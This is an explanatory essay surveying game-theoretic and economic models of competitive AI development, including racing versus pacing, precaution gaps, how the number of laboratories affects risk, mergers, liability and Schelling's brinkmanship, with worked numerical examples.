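In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh replace the single act of deployment with gradual development. At every moment, each of two firms chooses a development speed between 0 and 1. The capability frontier is the level of the more advanced firm. The safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research can handle, rises at a fixed speed, g. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. When the frontier is above it, both firms face a common hazard rate, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits.

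A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a lower rate β. If both race at full speed, each firm's profits grow at α − β. If both pace, meaning they move along the safety threshold at speed g, profits grow at g(α − β) and there is no risk.

The result depends on the effective hazard. If the hazard jumps to a constant level as soon as the frontier passes the threshold, the effective hazard is simply that level. If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, the effective hazard is the constant rate that would make racing worth the same. Fudenberg and Koh first look for equilibria in which each firm's speed depends only on where the firms and the threshold currently stand. They find that:

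- below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not;
- between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria;
- above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and always racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The table also uses a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, with time measured in years. It shows each firm's total discounted profits as a multiple of its current yearly profits.

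| Hazard per year above the threshold | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Racing |
| 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.40 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Pacing |

At a hazard of 0.3, the firms have no reason to coordinate, because both earn more by racing. A firm that races sets the frontier itself, so whatever its rival does, it faces the same danger as if both raced and earns at least as much. An agreement to pace would therefore collapse.

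At a hazard of 0.75, both firms prefer pacing, and what each does depends on how its rival would respond. If its rival ignored it, a firm that sped up alone would gain 1 a year in extra profit growth, more than the hazard. But in the pacing equilibrium, a firm that falls behind races to catch up, so the firm that sped up never builds a lead and gains only 0.5 a year, less than the hazard.

In the racing equilibrium, the rival races regardless. If the firms are level, one that slows down loses profits without changing how far the frontier advances. A firm that is slightly ahead gains something by holding back at the threshold, because both firms stay safe until the rival catches up. In an example Fudenberg and Koh work out, with a small lead and an effective hazard of 0.9, holding back and then resuming the race is worth 0.340 to the leader, while racing immediately is worth 0.345. Above the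 upper cutoff, the safe interval is worth more to the leader than the lead it gives up, so it would hold back even if its rival never did.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4. If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, more patient firms are also more inclined to pace, because they care more about the greater dangers later in a race.

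### When the firms have already gone too far

Even firms following the pacing equilibrium will race if they start too far above the safety threshold. If they paused, they would give up growth and remain exposed to the state risk of their existing systems until safety research caught up.

In the example, setting the value of waiting equal to the value of racing gives the longest pause that two level firms would accept. At a hazard of 0.75 a year, it is about one month. At 5 a year, it is about four months. But at 20 a year, it drops to less than three, because the firms would probably be ruined before the pause was over. So a more likely disaster at first makes firms more willing to stop, and eventually makes them less willing. (The high discount rate makes all these pauses short, so the months are only useful for comparison.)

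In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, only further development creates danger, so firms that stop are safe at once. To predict whether real firms will stop, we would need to know how much of the danger comes from systems they already have.

### When rivals can't see each other's progress

Hidden internal models make pacing harder to sustain, and Fudenberg and Koh calculate how much secrecy is possible before pacing breaks down. They add a fixed delay before a firm's new capability becomes visible and starts to produce profits and danger. A firm can secretly build a lead equal to the delay times 1 − g, and it keeps that lead even if its rival starts racing when it discovers the lead.

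Greater danger makes up for some secrecy. With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.75, the threat of a race sustains pacing only if the delay is at most about three months. The limit rises to about seven months at a hazard of 0.9, and at 1 or above, pacing can survive any delay.

However, Fudenberg and Koh also find that racing remains an equilibrium at every delay, however high the hazard. If a firm is sure that its rival will race whatever happens, it can't stop the frontier from advancing by slowing down. The earlier result requires each firm's plan to make sense from any position the race could reach, while this one uses a weaker definition of equilibrium. Still, it suggests that great danger may not be enough to end a race between firms that don't expect each other to slow down.

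Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR, which tests AI models, could shorten the delay by reporting progress before deployment. This would help sustain pacing when firms prefer it, but not at a hazard of 0.3, where they would rather race.

Trust matters as well as visibility. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm is unsure whether its rival is rational or will never stop. If firms have little trust that their rival is rational, every equilibrium leads to disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, they may stop immediately or race until disaster. At high levels, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Faster detection can make things worse at intermediate levels, because a firm is tempted to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. Once detection is fast enough, stopping immediately becomes stable again.

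### Whether a laggard deploys early

Tan's sides are equally advanced, but in many races one is behind. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, ask when states deploy a technology before learning how to reduce its risks. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard deploys a risky version only if it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is close behind, it deploys a risky version even without catching up. In that case the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up, so an even race can be safer than one in which a hostile rival is slightly behind.

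A simple example shows how this differs from Tan's case. Suppose the leader will finish safely if nobody interferes. If the laggard deploys now, it has a 20% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a 70% chance of failing and letting the leader win. If winning is worth W = 10, losing is worth L = 0, and a disaster does harm D, then deploying is worth 2 − 0.1D to the laggard and waiting is worth 0. The laggard deploys if D is below 20 and waits if D is above 20.

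The shared loss deters the laggard because the danger would exist only if the laggard deployed, so D does not cancel out when it compares deploying with waiting. If the laggard were less capable, with only a 2% chance of winning, a D of just over 2 would deter it. But if defeat were as bad as the disaster (L = −D), the laggard would deploy however large D was.

Making a technology safer can also raise the chance of disaster, because a competitor that was waiting may decide to deploy it. At D = 25, the laggard in the example waits, so the chance of disaster is zero. If safety research reduced the risk from its deploying early from 10% to 7%, the laggard would deploy, and the chance of disaster would rise to 7%. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. They find that it can weaken or reverse the benefit of making the riskiest technologies safer when competitors are not yet deploying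 them.

### What a contestant can change by holding back

Whether the severity of a disaster deters a contestant depends largely on whether holding back makes the disaster less likely. In Tan's comparison it doesn't, because the rival deploys at the same moment with the same risk. Suppose instead that holding back delays deployment until the rival's chance of safety has risen from 0.5 to 0.6. Ignoring the cost of the delay itself, the value at which a side deploys rises from 2 to 4 when D = 10, and to 22 when D = 100. (Tan contrasts the race with a nuclear standoff for a similar reason, since a state that refrains from a first strike can preserve the peace.)

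Severity also matters in the model of gradual development, although Fudenberg and Koh vary only the hazard. At a hazard of 0.3, racing is worth 0.43 and pacing 0.40. If a disaster also cost each firm half a year's profits at the current rate, racing would be worth 0.37, and both firms would prefer to pace. A worse disaster can therefore lead firms to pace, just as a more likely one can, provided that each firm's restraint leads its rival to slow down too.

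The two models therefore suit different stages of a race. While progress is gradual and visible, firms have a reason to hold back because their rivals might respond, and a greater danger strengthens that reason. If one side could finish with a single secret step, its rival could not respond, and Tan's result would apply better. Warning both sides that a disaster would be worse than they thought would then do little to stop them. Evidence that their own systems are likely to fail would have more effect, because it would reduce what each expected to gain by finishing first.

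## How far racing falls short of the best precaution

The precaution gap is the difference between the precaution that competitors choose in equilibrium and the precaution that would be best for a stated group. That group might be the competitors, everyone alive, or everyone alive plus future generations. In Tan's example, deployment was best for the two sides together only if the technology was worth more than 22. If bystanders stood to lose another 1,000 and gained nothing from the technology, the threshold would be 1,022.

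In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, full safety is best both for the teams as a group and for everyone else. Take two teams that know nothing about capabilities, with μ = 1 and e = 1. In equilibrium, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and expects a payoff of 0.25. If both took every precaution, each would still win half the time and would expect a payoff of 0.5. Cutting corners helps one team overtake the other, but one of them wins either way, so the two together gain nothing from it.

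In the model, full safety is the best precaution because delay does no harm. Safety puts a team behind its rival, but the technology is worth the same whenever it arrives. If delay did harm, the best precaution could be less than full safety, and groups could disagree about how much is best.

### What a month of delay is worth

Gan treats delay as a loss and calculates how much delay competitors would accept. In the model, three AI laboratories pass through a takeoff period, which begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory uses 5% of its computing power for safety research. It chooses a fixed share for capability research and uses the rest to serve customers.

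If all three put 50% into capability research, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of a catastrophe that wipes out every laboratory's stake. Because computing power doubles every six months whatever the laboratories do, halving the share to 25% delays the end of the period by only about four months.

Gan defines the value of a month as the reduction in cumulative hazard from arriving one month later. At 50% research, the safety knowledge gained in an extra month removes about 0.108 of cumulative hazard, while the added exposure to existing systems adds back about 0.026. The net reduction is 0.083 (the components are rounded), which Gan writes as 8.3% a month. A reduction of that size would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

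In Gan's baseline, another month of delay is worth less the more the laboratories slow down. They keep slowing until another month is worth no more than what they lose by waiting. Gan calls this point the hurdle.

### Three hurdles

Suppose first that a common rule sets one research share for all the laboratories, chosen to maximise their combined expected payoff. If everyone arrives a month later, nobody's chance of winning changes. The only cost is that the money comes a month later. Write r for the monthly discount rate (rather than the risk taken, as elsewhere), which Gan sets at 0.25%. The laboratories slow down until

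value of a month = r = 0.25%.

Next, suppose each laboratory chooses for itself, but the prize goes to one of them at random. A laboratory that delays by a month slows only one of the N projects, so the total hazard falls by only 1/N of the value of a month. Its rivals benefit just as much as it does, but it ignores their benefit. It still pays r for the delay, so it stops where

value of a month = Nr = 0.75%.

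In an actual race, the laboratory also loses ground to its rivals. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by a factor that depends on κ, the sensitivity of the contest. With κ = 0.075, a year's lead over two rivals who are level with each other raises a laboratory's chance of winning from 33% to 55%. Here π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to have at the end, rather than the chance of a safe deployment, as in Tan's model. Gan sets π at one half, which is its value if the prize is worth 3 and each of three laboratories keeps 1 whether or not it wins.

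Each laboratory then expects 2 if no catastrophe occurs. A month's delay lowers its chance of winning from 33.3% to 31.7% and its expected payoff from 2 to 1.95, a loss of 2.5%. In general this loss is κ(N − 1)π/N. Adding r gives a total cost of 2.75%. Since the laboratory's own delay removes only a third of the hazard that a joint delay would, the value of a month has to be three times that cost:

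value of a month = Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 8.25%, or about 8.3%.

| Regime | Hurdle, per month | Computing power for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They choose separately, with no contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
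| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

By Gan's formulas, the common rule would more than triple each laboratory's expected payoff. But most of the gain in safety depends on waiting for years. If the rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, it could lower the chance of catastrophe to 47% at best.

### How much of the gap the contest explains

The chance of catastrophe is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under the common rule. Removing the contest first lowers the chance from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If we instead start by making each laboratory count all the hazard it adds, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only the remaining 39% of the gap.

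The order of removal matters because the two causes multiply each other's effects. A month's delay causes a loss of 0.25% without the contest and 2.75% with it, and ignoring the rivals' benefit triples the loss in either case. Removing either cause undoes much of the effect of the other, so whichever is removed first accounts for most of the gap. By Gan's average over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, the gap would shrink to 21 points and the contest's average share to 44%.

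These percentages are not evidence that AI companies are racing mainly for the prize. Gan assumed that racing laboratories put half their computing power into research, then chose the value of κ that produces that share. Discounting and the ignored benefit to rivals supply only 0.75% of the 8.3% hurdle, so the contest had to supply the rest.

The laboratories may also choose the same speed because they think the danger is smaller. If they thought full speed carried about a 12% chance of catastrophe, they would choose 50% research even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gave a lower figure. Some of what Gan attributes to the contest could therefore come from disagreement about the risk, and weakening the contest wouldn't change that.

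### When only one laboratory holds back

If one laboratory cut its research to the common rule's 0.06%, its two rivals would cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one the common rule achieves. Most of this drop comes from the first laboratory's own cut, since the chance would fall to about 61% even if its rivals stayed at 50%. If the laboratory cut its research only to 10%, the chance would fall to 68%, compared with 52% if all three laboratories did so.

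In Gan's baseline, a large unilateral cut makes everyone noticeably safer and doesn't make the rivals speed up. But by Gan's formulas, the laboratory that makes the cut would lower its chance of winning the prize from a third to about 1%. Its expected payoff would fall by about a fifth, even though it would be more likely to survive. Each rival's expected payoff would more than double. Each laboratory would therefore much prefer that another one held back. A voluntary agreement to adopt the common share would also fail, because at that share any laboratory would gain by speeding up again.

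### How far to trust the numbers

Gan's working paper is unreviewed, and Gan discloses using an AI system to derive and check the algebra. The main inputs, including the 18 months, the 75% and the number of laboratories, come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan presents them as illustrative. The laboratories also can't change their research shares along the way, so unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, they can't punish a rival that speeds up.

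The 69-month figure is especially doubtful because laboratories that had almost stopped developing new models might not keep buying enough hardware to double their computing power every six months. At that rate, computing power would grow about 2,900-fold over the 69 months, so 0.06% of the final amount would be more than everything the laboratories had at the start.

The fixed safety effort also affects the risk. When Gan requires every laboratory to devote 25% of its effort to safety instead of 5%, the laboratories raise their research share to the maximum of 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. Making safety research a quarter more productive would lower the chance from 75% to 66%. It would fall to 63% if the laboratories didn't speed up in response.

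The order of the hurdles is more reliable than the numbers because it follows from the payoffs. If delay makes development safer, a laboratory that ignores the benefit to its rivals and fears losing the prize will accept less delay than the laboratories would choose together. If safety research achieved nothing, a month of delay would be a net loss, and laboratories would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

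### When competitors are too cautious

Competition can also delay a technology for too long. Choi and colleagues compare the choices of two competing firms with the choices that would maximise their joint profits. Each firm can deploy its product now or spend a period testing it. Deployment reveals whether the product is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe product. When the two products use similar methods, one firm's failure is also evidence that the other's product is unsafe.

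Suppose the products are so alike that both are safe or both are unsafe, with equal probability. A safe product earns 10 in each of two periods, and an unsafe one costs 15 in damages. If both firms deploy, they share the earnings and the damages equally. A firm that deploys first keeps 60% of the market later. Tests catch 70% of unsafe products.

If both firms deploy now, each expects to earn 1.25. If only one deploys, it expects 0.5, while its rival expects 2 because it loses nothing if the product fails and gets 40% of the market if it works. If both test, each expects about 0.59. So neither firm deploys, although both would earn more if both did.

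With other numbers, the same model produces a rush. Suppose tests catch every fault, damages are 12 and the first firm keeps 80% of the market. If both firms wait, each expects 2.5, but a firm that deploys while the other waits expects 3. Both therefore deploy, and each expects only 2. Choi and colleagues find that a rush becomes more likely as the first-mover advantage grows and, in most cases, as the firms' technologies become more alike.

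However, the public may be better off with a longer delay than suits the firms. Choi and colleagues show that welfare is highest when neither firm deploys in the first period, provided the harm to society is large enough and later years don't count for much more than the present.

Excess caution also depends on the waiting firm being safe from its rival's mistakes, and in a shared disaster it would not be. If both firms lost 7.5 from a failure no matter who had deployed, the waiting firm's expected payoff would be −1.75 instead of 2, and it would do better to deploy too.

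### What delay costs everyone else

Gan's common rule takes no account of the benefits that the public misses during a delay. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers a planner who acts for everyone and must decide how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but might end humanity. The planner should continue as long as

(yearly chance of extinction) × (value of a year of life) ≤ yearly growth,

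where the value of a year of life is measured in years of consumption. For an average American, Jones puts it at about 6, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption is around $40,000. If AI raises consumption by 10% a year with a 1% chance of extinction, the expected loss is 6% and the planner continues. At a 2% chance, the loss is 12% and the planner stops at once. (Jones made up both chances for illustration.)

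As people get richer, extra money does less for them, and a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption. The planner eventually stops running the AI, but when depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks. If every doubling of consumption adds equally to well-being, a planner facing the 1% chance runs the AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is one in three. If well-being has an upper limit, the planner might stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%.

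Poorer people would accept more risk. In that second case, someone with half the average American's consumption would value a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption and would want to continue even at a 2% chance of extinction. So there may be no single level of precaution that is best for everyone alive.

Jones's planner can reduce the risk by stopping sooner, but waiting doesn't make the AI safer. An online extension of *The AI Dilemma* considers pauses, and its author, after correcting an error in August 2025, reported that a pause is best in some cases. A planner could also spend money on safety. Jones cites a value of about $10 million for the remaining life of a 40-year-old, so removing a 1% risk of extinction would be worth about $100,000 to that person, without counting anyone born later. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones 2025) lists a follow-up paper on how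 much society should spend on reducing this risk.

The strongest case for speed is that delay leads to deaths as well as financial losses. Jones finds that if AI also reduced mortality, even large risks of extinction could be acceptable, because the lives saved would offset the lives at risk.

We can check how much this matters in Gan's calibration. Suppose that a catastrophe would kill everyone, that the technology would end death from disease and old age, and that people care only about living to see it. A month's delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard by more than a person's chance of dying that month. The world's average death rate is about 0.8% a year, which makes the threshold 0.07% a month. That is below the common rule's 0.25%, so the average person would want to go even more slowly. Someone with a 5% chance of dying within the year would have a threshold of about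 0.4%, and would want to go faster than the common rule but far more slowly than the race.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to delay forever, but in this calibration it doesn't justify racing. It would be much stronger if the danger were small or if we learned little about how to reduce it while waiting. Choi and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by the economist Joshua Gans, which finds that whether to delay AI depends on how people learn about its harms and whether those harms can be reversed.

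Counting future people strengthens the case for caution. Extinction would prevent all of them from ever living, while a delay of a few years would do most of them very little harm. The hurdle would be close to zero, as long as the delay wasn't itself dangerous.

### What could narrow the gap

Liability would make a firm count some of the harm it does to others. Choi and colleagues calculate that a firm should bear the same share of the harm as it receives of the benefits, so a firm whose customers gain 4 for every 1 it earns should pay a fifth of the damage. This requires a court that can trace the harm and a firm that can pay, and after the worst disasters there may be neither. A common rule on speed works only if it binds every laboratory and the others can detect a breach, because a laboratory that secretly speeds up gains on the rest. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which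 six companies signed voluntarily in September 2026, sets no limit on speed. A windfall clause would also weaken the contest, but only if firms trust the winner to pay. Bova and colleagues suggest that such a clause take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no firm gives up anything alone. They also note that the winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal attempts to enforce its promise.

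## How adding rivals changes precaution and total risk

An extra rival can make a race more dangerous in three ways. It lowers every contestant's chance of winning, so each contestant is less likely to be hurt by its own recklessness. It gives the others one more competitor to overtake. And the new rival's project may cause a disaster.

### Why one model reaches zero and another doesn't

In the two models above where contestants choose their own level of risk, each cuts corners until

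(extra chance of winning) × (value of winning) = (chance of winning anyway) × (cost of a disaster).

Each of n equal contestants has a 1/n chance of winning without cutting safety further, but how much a cut adds to that chance depends on the model. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, lowering safety by 0.01 raises a team's chance of winning by 0.01/μ, however many teams there are. Adding teams gives each one more rivals to pass, but passing a rival only helps if nobody else is still ahead, and these two effects cancel. The safety level, s = μ/(en), therefore falls towards zero in proportion to 1/n.

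In the illustration where contestants choose both effort and risk, each unit of risk adds k(n − 1)/n² to a contestant's chance of winning. This gain falls almost as fast as 1/n. The gain relative to the loss therefore grows only in proportion to (n − 1)/n, which is 0.5 for two contestants, 0.8 for five, and always below 1.

| Contestants (W = 10, L = 0, D = 5) | Chance of no disaster, s = μ/(en) with μ = 1 | Chance of no disaster, effort and risk with k = 6 |
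|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.3125 |
| 20 | 0.075 | 0.263 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.25 |

If one of fifty contestants takes one more percentage point of risk, its chance of winning rises from 2% to 3% in the first model and from 2% to about 2.1% in the second.

The first model is so sensitive to the number of teams because no capability can exceed μ. In a large field, many teams are bunched just below that ceiling, and a tiny cut in safety moves a team past several of them. Suppose instead that capability has no ceiling and follows an exponential distribution, so that whatever level a team has reached, the chance that it is at least one unit above that level is the same. The best team's average lead over the second-best is then the same with two teams as with two hundred. The same steps give s = m/e, where m is the average capability, so the number of teams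 makes no difference.

The bleakest result therefore depends on an untested assumption about talent. Bunching seems plausible if the leading companies hire from the same pool of people and buy the same chips, but less so if one exceptional idea can decide the race.

Fudenberg and Koh find a different kind of limit in *Racing to Ruin*. If two firms can each see when the other stops, they go at least as far as a monopolist would, but both eventually stop. The argument extends to any number of firms, because each firm that stops knows the others will see it, and the last one left prefers to stop too.

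That point can still move as firms are added. Suppose firms divide a fixed market, and another month of development makes a firm's product 10% stronger at winning customers. Two evenly matched firms would then stop at the latest when the hazard reached 5% a month, and five such firms would stop by 8%. No firm would continue past 10%, however many rivals it had. But these limits depend on every firm seeing immediately when another stops, which is probably harder to arrange among five firms than between two.

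These calculations count only the danger from the leading project. If every project can cause a disaster, the dangers also compound, as in the formula sⁿ above.

### When a crowded race is safer

Armstrong and colleagues found one case in which extra teams can reduce the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, it takes every precaution once that capability reaches en − e + 1, or n when e = 1. The most capable team always wins, so a disaster can happen only if every team is below this level.

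With μ = 10 and e = 1, two teams both have capability below 2 in 4% of races. The winner's average risk in those races is one in three, so the overall risk is 1.3%. Five teams all have capability below 5 in 3.1% of races, where the winner's average risk is one in six, so the overall risk is 0.5%. The risk is lower with five teams because a weak team, though it still cuts corners, rarely beats that many rivals.

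| Teams (μ = 10, e = 1) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |
| 10 | 0% | 9% | 38% |
| 20 | 50% | 52% | 58% |

Adding teams lowers the risk only up to a point, because each extra team also raises the capability at which a team stops cutting corners. In this example, the risk is lowest with four or five teams and far higher with ten than with two.

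The exception also applies mainly to races that are already fairly safe. At e = 1, five teams are safer than two only if μ is above about 7.3, where two teams run a risk of 2.5% or less. At e = 0.5, μ must be above about 3.8, where two teams run a risk of about 5% or less.

A regulator could hardly create this situation by breaking up a large project, because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, the separated teams would have to forget each other's capabilities. If they remembered, the race would be closer to the last column of the table, where every added team increases the risk of disaster.

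### When firms divide their resources between speed and safety

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that puts more resources into speed is more likely to reach artificial general intelligence first. Putting more into safety makes the technology less likely to cause a catastrophe but delays its arrival. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, so the technology arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

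Above a certain market size, firms race for a technology with a negative expected value. Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but it lowers the danger in markets below that size and raises it in larger ones.

A simplified race, which is not their model, shows how this change of direction can happen. Each of n firms has resources R and puts a share r of them into speed. Its chance of finishing per year is rR, and if it finishes, the chance of disaster is r. As before, W = 10, L = 0 and D = 5, and payoffs lose value at 10% a year until the race ends.

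Let U be what a firm expects from the race as a whole. Putting a little more into speed brings in extra expected payoff at a rate proportional to 10 − 30r. It also makes the race likelier to end now, which costs the firm U. The best choice is therefore

10 − 30r = U, or r = (10 − U)/30.

A firm takes a risk of one third if the race is worth nothing to it. It takes less risk if the race has a positive value, because it then has something to protect, and more if the value is negative, because a long, careful race is no longer worth preserving.

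Extra resources bring the finish closer, so discounting shrinks the final payoffs less. This makes a positive U larger and a negative U more negative. With four firms, each has a one in four chance of winning a prize that survives two thirds of the time, so its expected gain is 1.67. Its expected loss from a disaster is also 1.67, so U is zero and four is the critical number of firms.

| Firms | Risk when R = 0.1 | Risk when R = 1 | Value of the race to each firm when R = 1 |
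|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 18% | 4.7 |
| 2 | 31% | 27% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 33% | 33% | 0 |
| 8 | 36% | 37% | −1.0 |

With eight firms and R = 1, a firm that quit alone would have an expected payoff of −1.8, compared with −1.0 if it stayed, so it stays in the race. If the firms instead shared a fixed pool of R = 2, the risk of disaster would rise from 14% with one firm to 27% with two, 33% with four and 36% with eight.

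The change of direction matters for proposals to limit computing power. In an account of the paper published by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the paper's three authors work, Wioletta Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting the rest, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress. In a market with few firms, restricting their resources could make the technology more dangerous. This effect appears much weaker in a crowded market, where multiplying resources by ten changes the risk by only one percentage point in the simplified race.

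### A cautious public competitor

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project can improve welfare in some environments, even though it adds a competitor. UChicago Harris explains that such a project could offer a safer route to the technology and encourage private firms to be more careful.

In the simplified race, the public project lowers the overall chance of disaster, but its effect on private firms depends on what they get if it wins. Suppose two private firms with R = 1 face a public project that has equal resources but puts only a tenth of its resources into speed. If the project's success is worth nothing to the firms, they expect to gain less from the race, and their risk rises from 27% to 28%. The overall chance of disaster still falls from 27% to 25% because the public project wins 15% of the time.

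If the public project would share its technology, so that its safe success was worth 5 to each private firm, the firms would lower their own risk to 26%, and the overall chance of disaster would fall to 23%. A public project therefore seems more useful if it promises to share what it builds. Whether or not it shares, it can't do much if it is so slow that it almost never wins.

### Two laboratories, three, four and five

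In Gan's model, each added laboratory brings its own computing power, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also consider how a fixed pool is divided. The hurdle, which is the monthly reduction in hazard that would persuade a laboratory to accept more delay, is

Nr + κ(N − 1)Π/(Π + NB),

where r is again Gan's monthly discount rate, Π is the prize and B is what each laboratory keeps whether or not it wins. Another laboratory raises the hurdle because each one counts a smaller fraction of the total hazard and has one more rival to take the prize from. The prize becomes a smaller fraction of what the industry stands to gain, but Gan proves that this never fully offsets the extra rival.

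With Π = 3B, the hurdle is 5.0% a month for two laboratories, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. The takeoff period lasts 28 months with two laboratories and 18 months with three. With four or five, the laboratories put everything into capability except the fixed 5% that goes to safety research, and the period lasts less than 15 months.

These results assume that adding a laboratory doesn't change the total hazard at a given research share, so each laboratory becomes less dangerous as more join. Gan also considers the case where each laboratory stays as hazardous as it is in a three-laboratory race. The last two columns are approximate because they come from applying Gan's formula for that case and interpolating between the published results.

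| Laboratories | Research share, total hazard fixed | Chance of catastrophe | Research share, each one's hazard fixed | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 53% | 34% | 55% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 95% | 81% | 43% | 83% |
| 5 | 95% | 81% | 34% | 87% |

Adding laboratories can raise total risk even as each one becomes more careful. When each laboratory's hazard is fixed, research is fastest with three laboratories and slower with four or five. A fourth laboratory no longer reduces the fraction of the hazard that the others take into account, and it leaves each with less chance of the prize. Five laboratories would develop at about the same speed as two but create two and a half times as much hazard.

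The 75% for three laboratories is an input, so the table only shows how risk might change from that starting point. A laboratory with no rivals would follow the common rule, with a 6% chance of catastrophe if total hazard is fixed. In that case, going from three laboratories to two would reduce the risk by 22 percentage points, and going from two to one would reduce it by another 47.

The number of laboratories also affects how the others respond when one holds back slightly. Gan finds that they slow down if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2) and speed up if it is smaller. With a prize of 3B, a single rival slows down, two rivals don't react, and three or more would speed up if they weren't already at the maximum. In a large field, each laboratory has a small chance of winning, and when that chance improves because a rival holds back, another month's lead becomes more valuable.

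UChicago Harris reports a more hopeful result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which competitors should slow down when a rival convincingly commits to caution. Gan's condition suggests it would be unwise to count on this in a crowded race.

### Whether to reduce the number of contestants

Armstrong and colleagues say that encouraging groups to merge is the most useful way to change the number of teams. In their model, the effect depends on which groups merge. With five teams, public capabilities and μ = e = 1, the chance of disaster is 83%. If the two strongest teams merged without gaining capability, their average lead over the next team would double, and the risk would fall to 67%. If the two weakest merged instead, the risk would stay at 83%.

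A merger can't make the remaining firm's interests the same as the public's. Choi and colleagues find that even a monopolist needs the matching liability described earlier. They also warn that if hospitals and banks relied on a few AI systems, one fault could disrupt many of them at once.

Another danger is concentrated power. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* relays a warning that a company with a decisive advantage could use its economic dominance to gain political control, and even create "a world government dictatorship".

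Whether the risk of dictatorship outweighs the safety gained from a merger depends on how dangerous the race is. Suppose a single laboratory that avoided catastrophe would become a dictatorship half the time, and that a dictatorship would be half as bad as a catastrophe. The expected harm would equal that of about 24 percentage points of catastrophe risk. In Gan's baseline, replacing three laboratories with one removes 69 points of that risk, so a merger would be worthwhile. In the version where racing carries a 25% risk, it removes only 21 points, so three laboratories would be better if their race carried no danger of dictatorship.

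But a race may also end in dictatorship. If the winner takes everything, rivals only delay the concentration of power, and the objection to merging is much weaker. The objection is stronger if several companies would survive without a merger and limit one another. Choi and colleagues cite work by Korinek and Vipra on how a leading laboratory could use its own AI to pull further ahead, so the number of serious contestants might fall even without mergers.

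A merged project would also have fewer rivals with a reason to find and publicise its mistakes. In Gan's baseline, going from three laboratories to two lowers the cumulative hazard from 1.39 to 0.76. If the remaining two kept the same speed, losing the third laboratory's scrutiny would have to raise the hazard by more than 80% to cancel this reduction. An increase that large seems unlikely if the merger leaves two strong competitors, but more plausible if it leaves a single secretive project.

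Competition law, by contrast, usually aims to keep markets open to more rivals. Choi and colleagues examined reports on AI markets by the Portuguese, French, British and Japanese competition authorities and found none that systematically considered how competition affects safety. They suggest international rivalry may be one reason, since countries that want to keep up have a motive to make entry easier. Such rivalry also limits what a national merger could achieve, because the merged company would still be racing against foreign ones.

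Agreements on safety standards may face fewer legal obstacles than agreements on prices. Gan notes that the US Department of Justice weighs the benefits and harms of research ventures and standards that qualify, instead of banning them outright. Gan argues that the law could treat limits on the speed of research differently from limits on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

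Laboratories could also remain separate but publish every capability finding immediately. In Gan's model, none could then get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard that its research added, so any number of laboratories would choose the same pace as under the common rule. This would avoid putting one company in charge, but it would fail if laboratories delayed publication or kept some research private. It would also give the findings to foreign competitors, whom Gan leaves out of the model.

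## Competing by accepting a greater risk of disaster

In the races described so far, contestants accept danger to go faster. A contestant can also use danger to put pressure on a rival. Suppose two people are in a rowing boat and one wants the other to row. "Row, or I'll drown us both" is hard to believe, because the speaker would drown too. But the speaker can rock the boat, which might then tip over whatever either of them wants, and the other person can end the danger by rowing.

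The boat example comes from Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), first published in 1960. Schelling, an economist, defines brinkmanship as deliberately creating a recognizable risk of war that one does not completely control.

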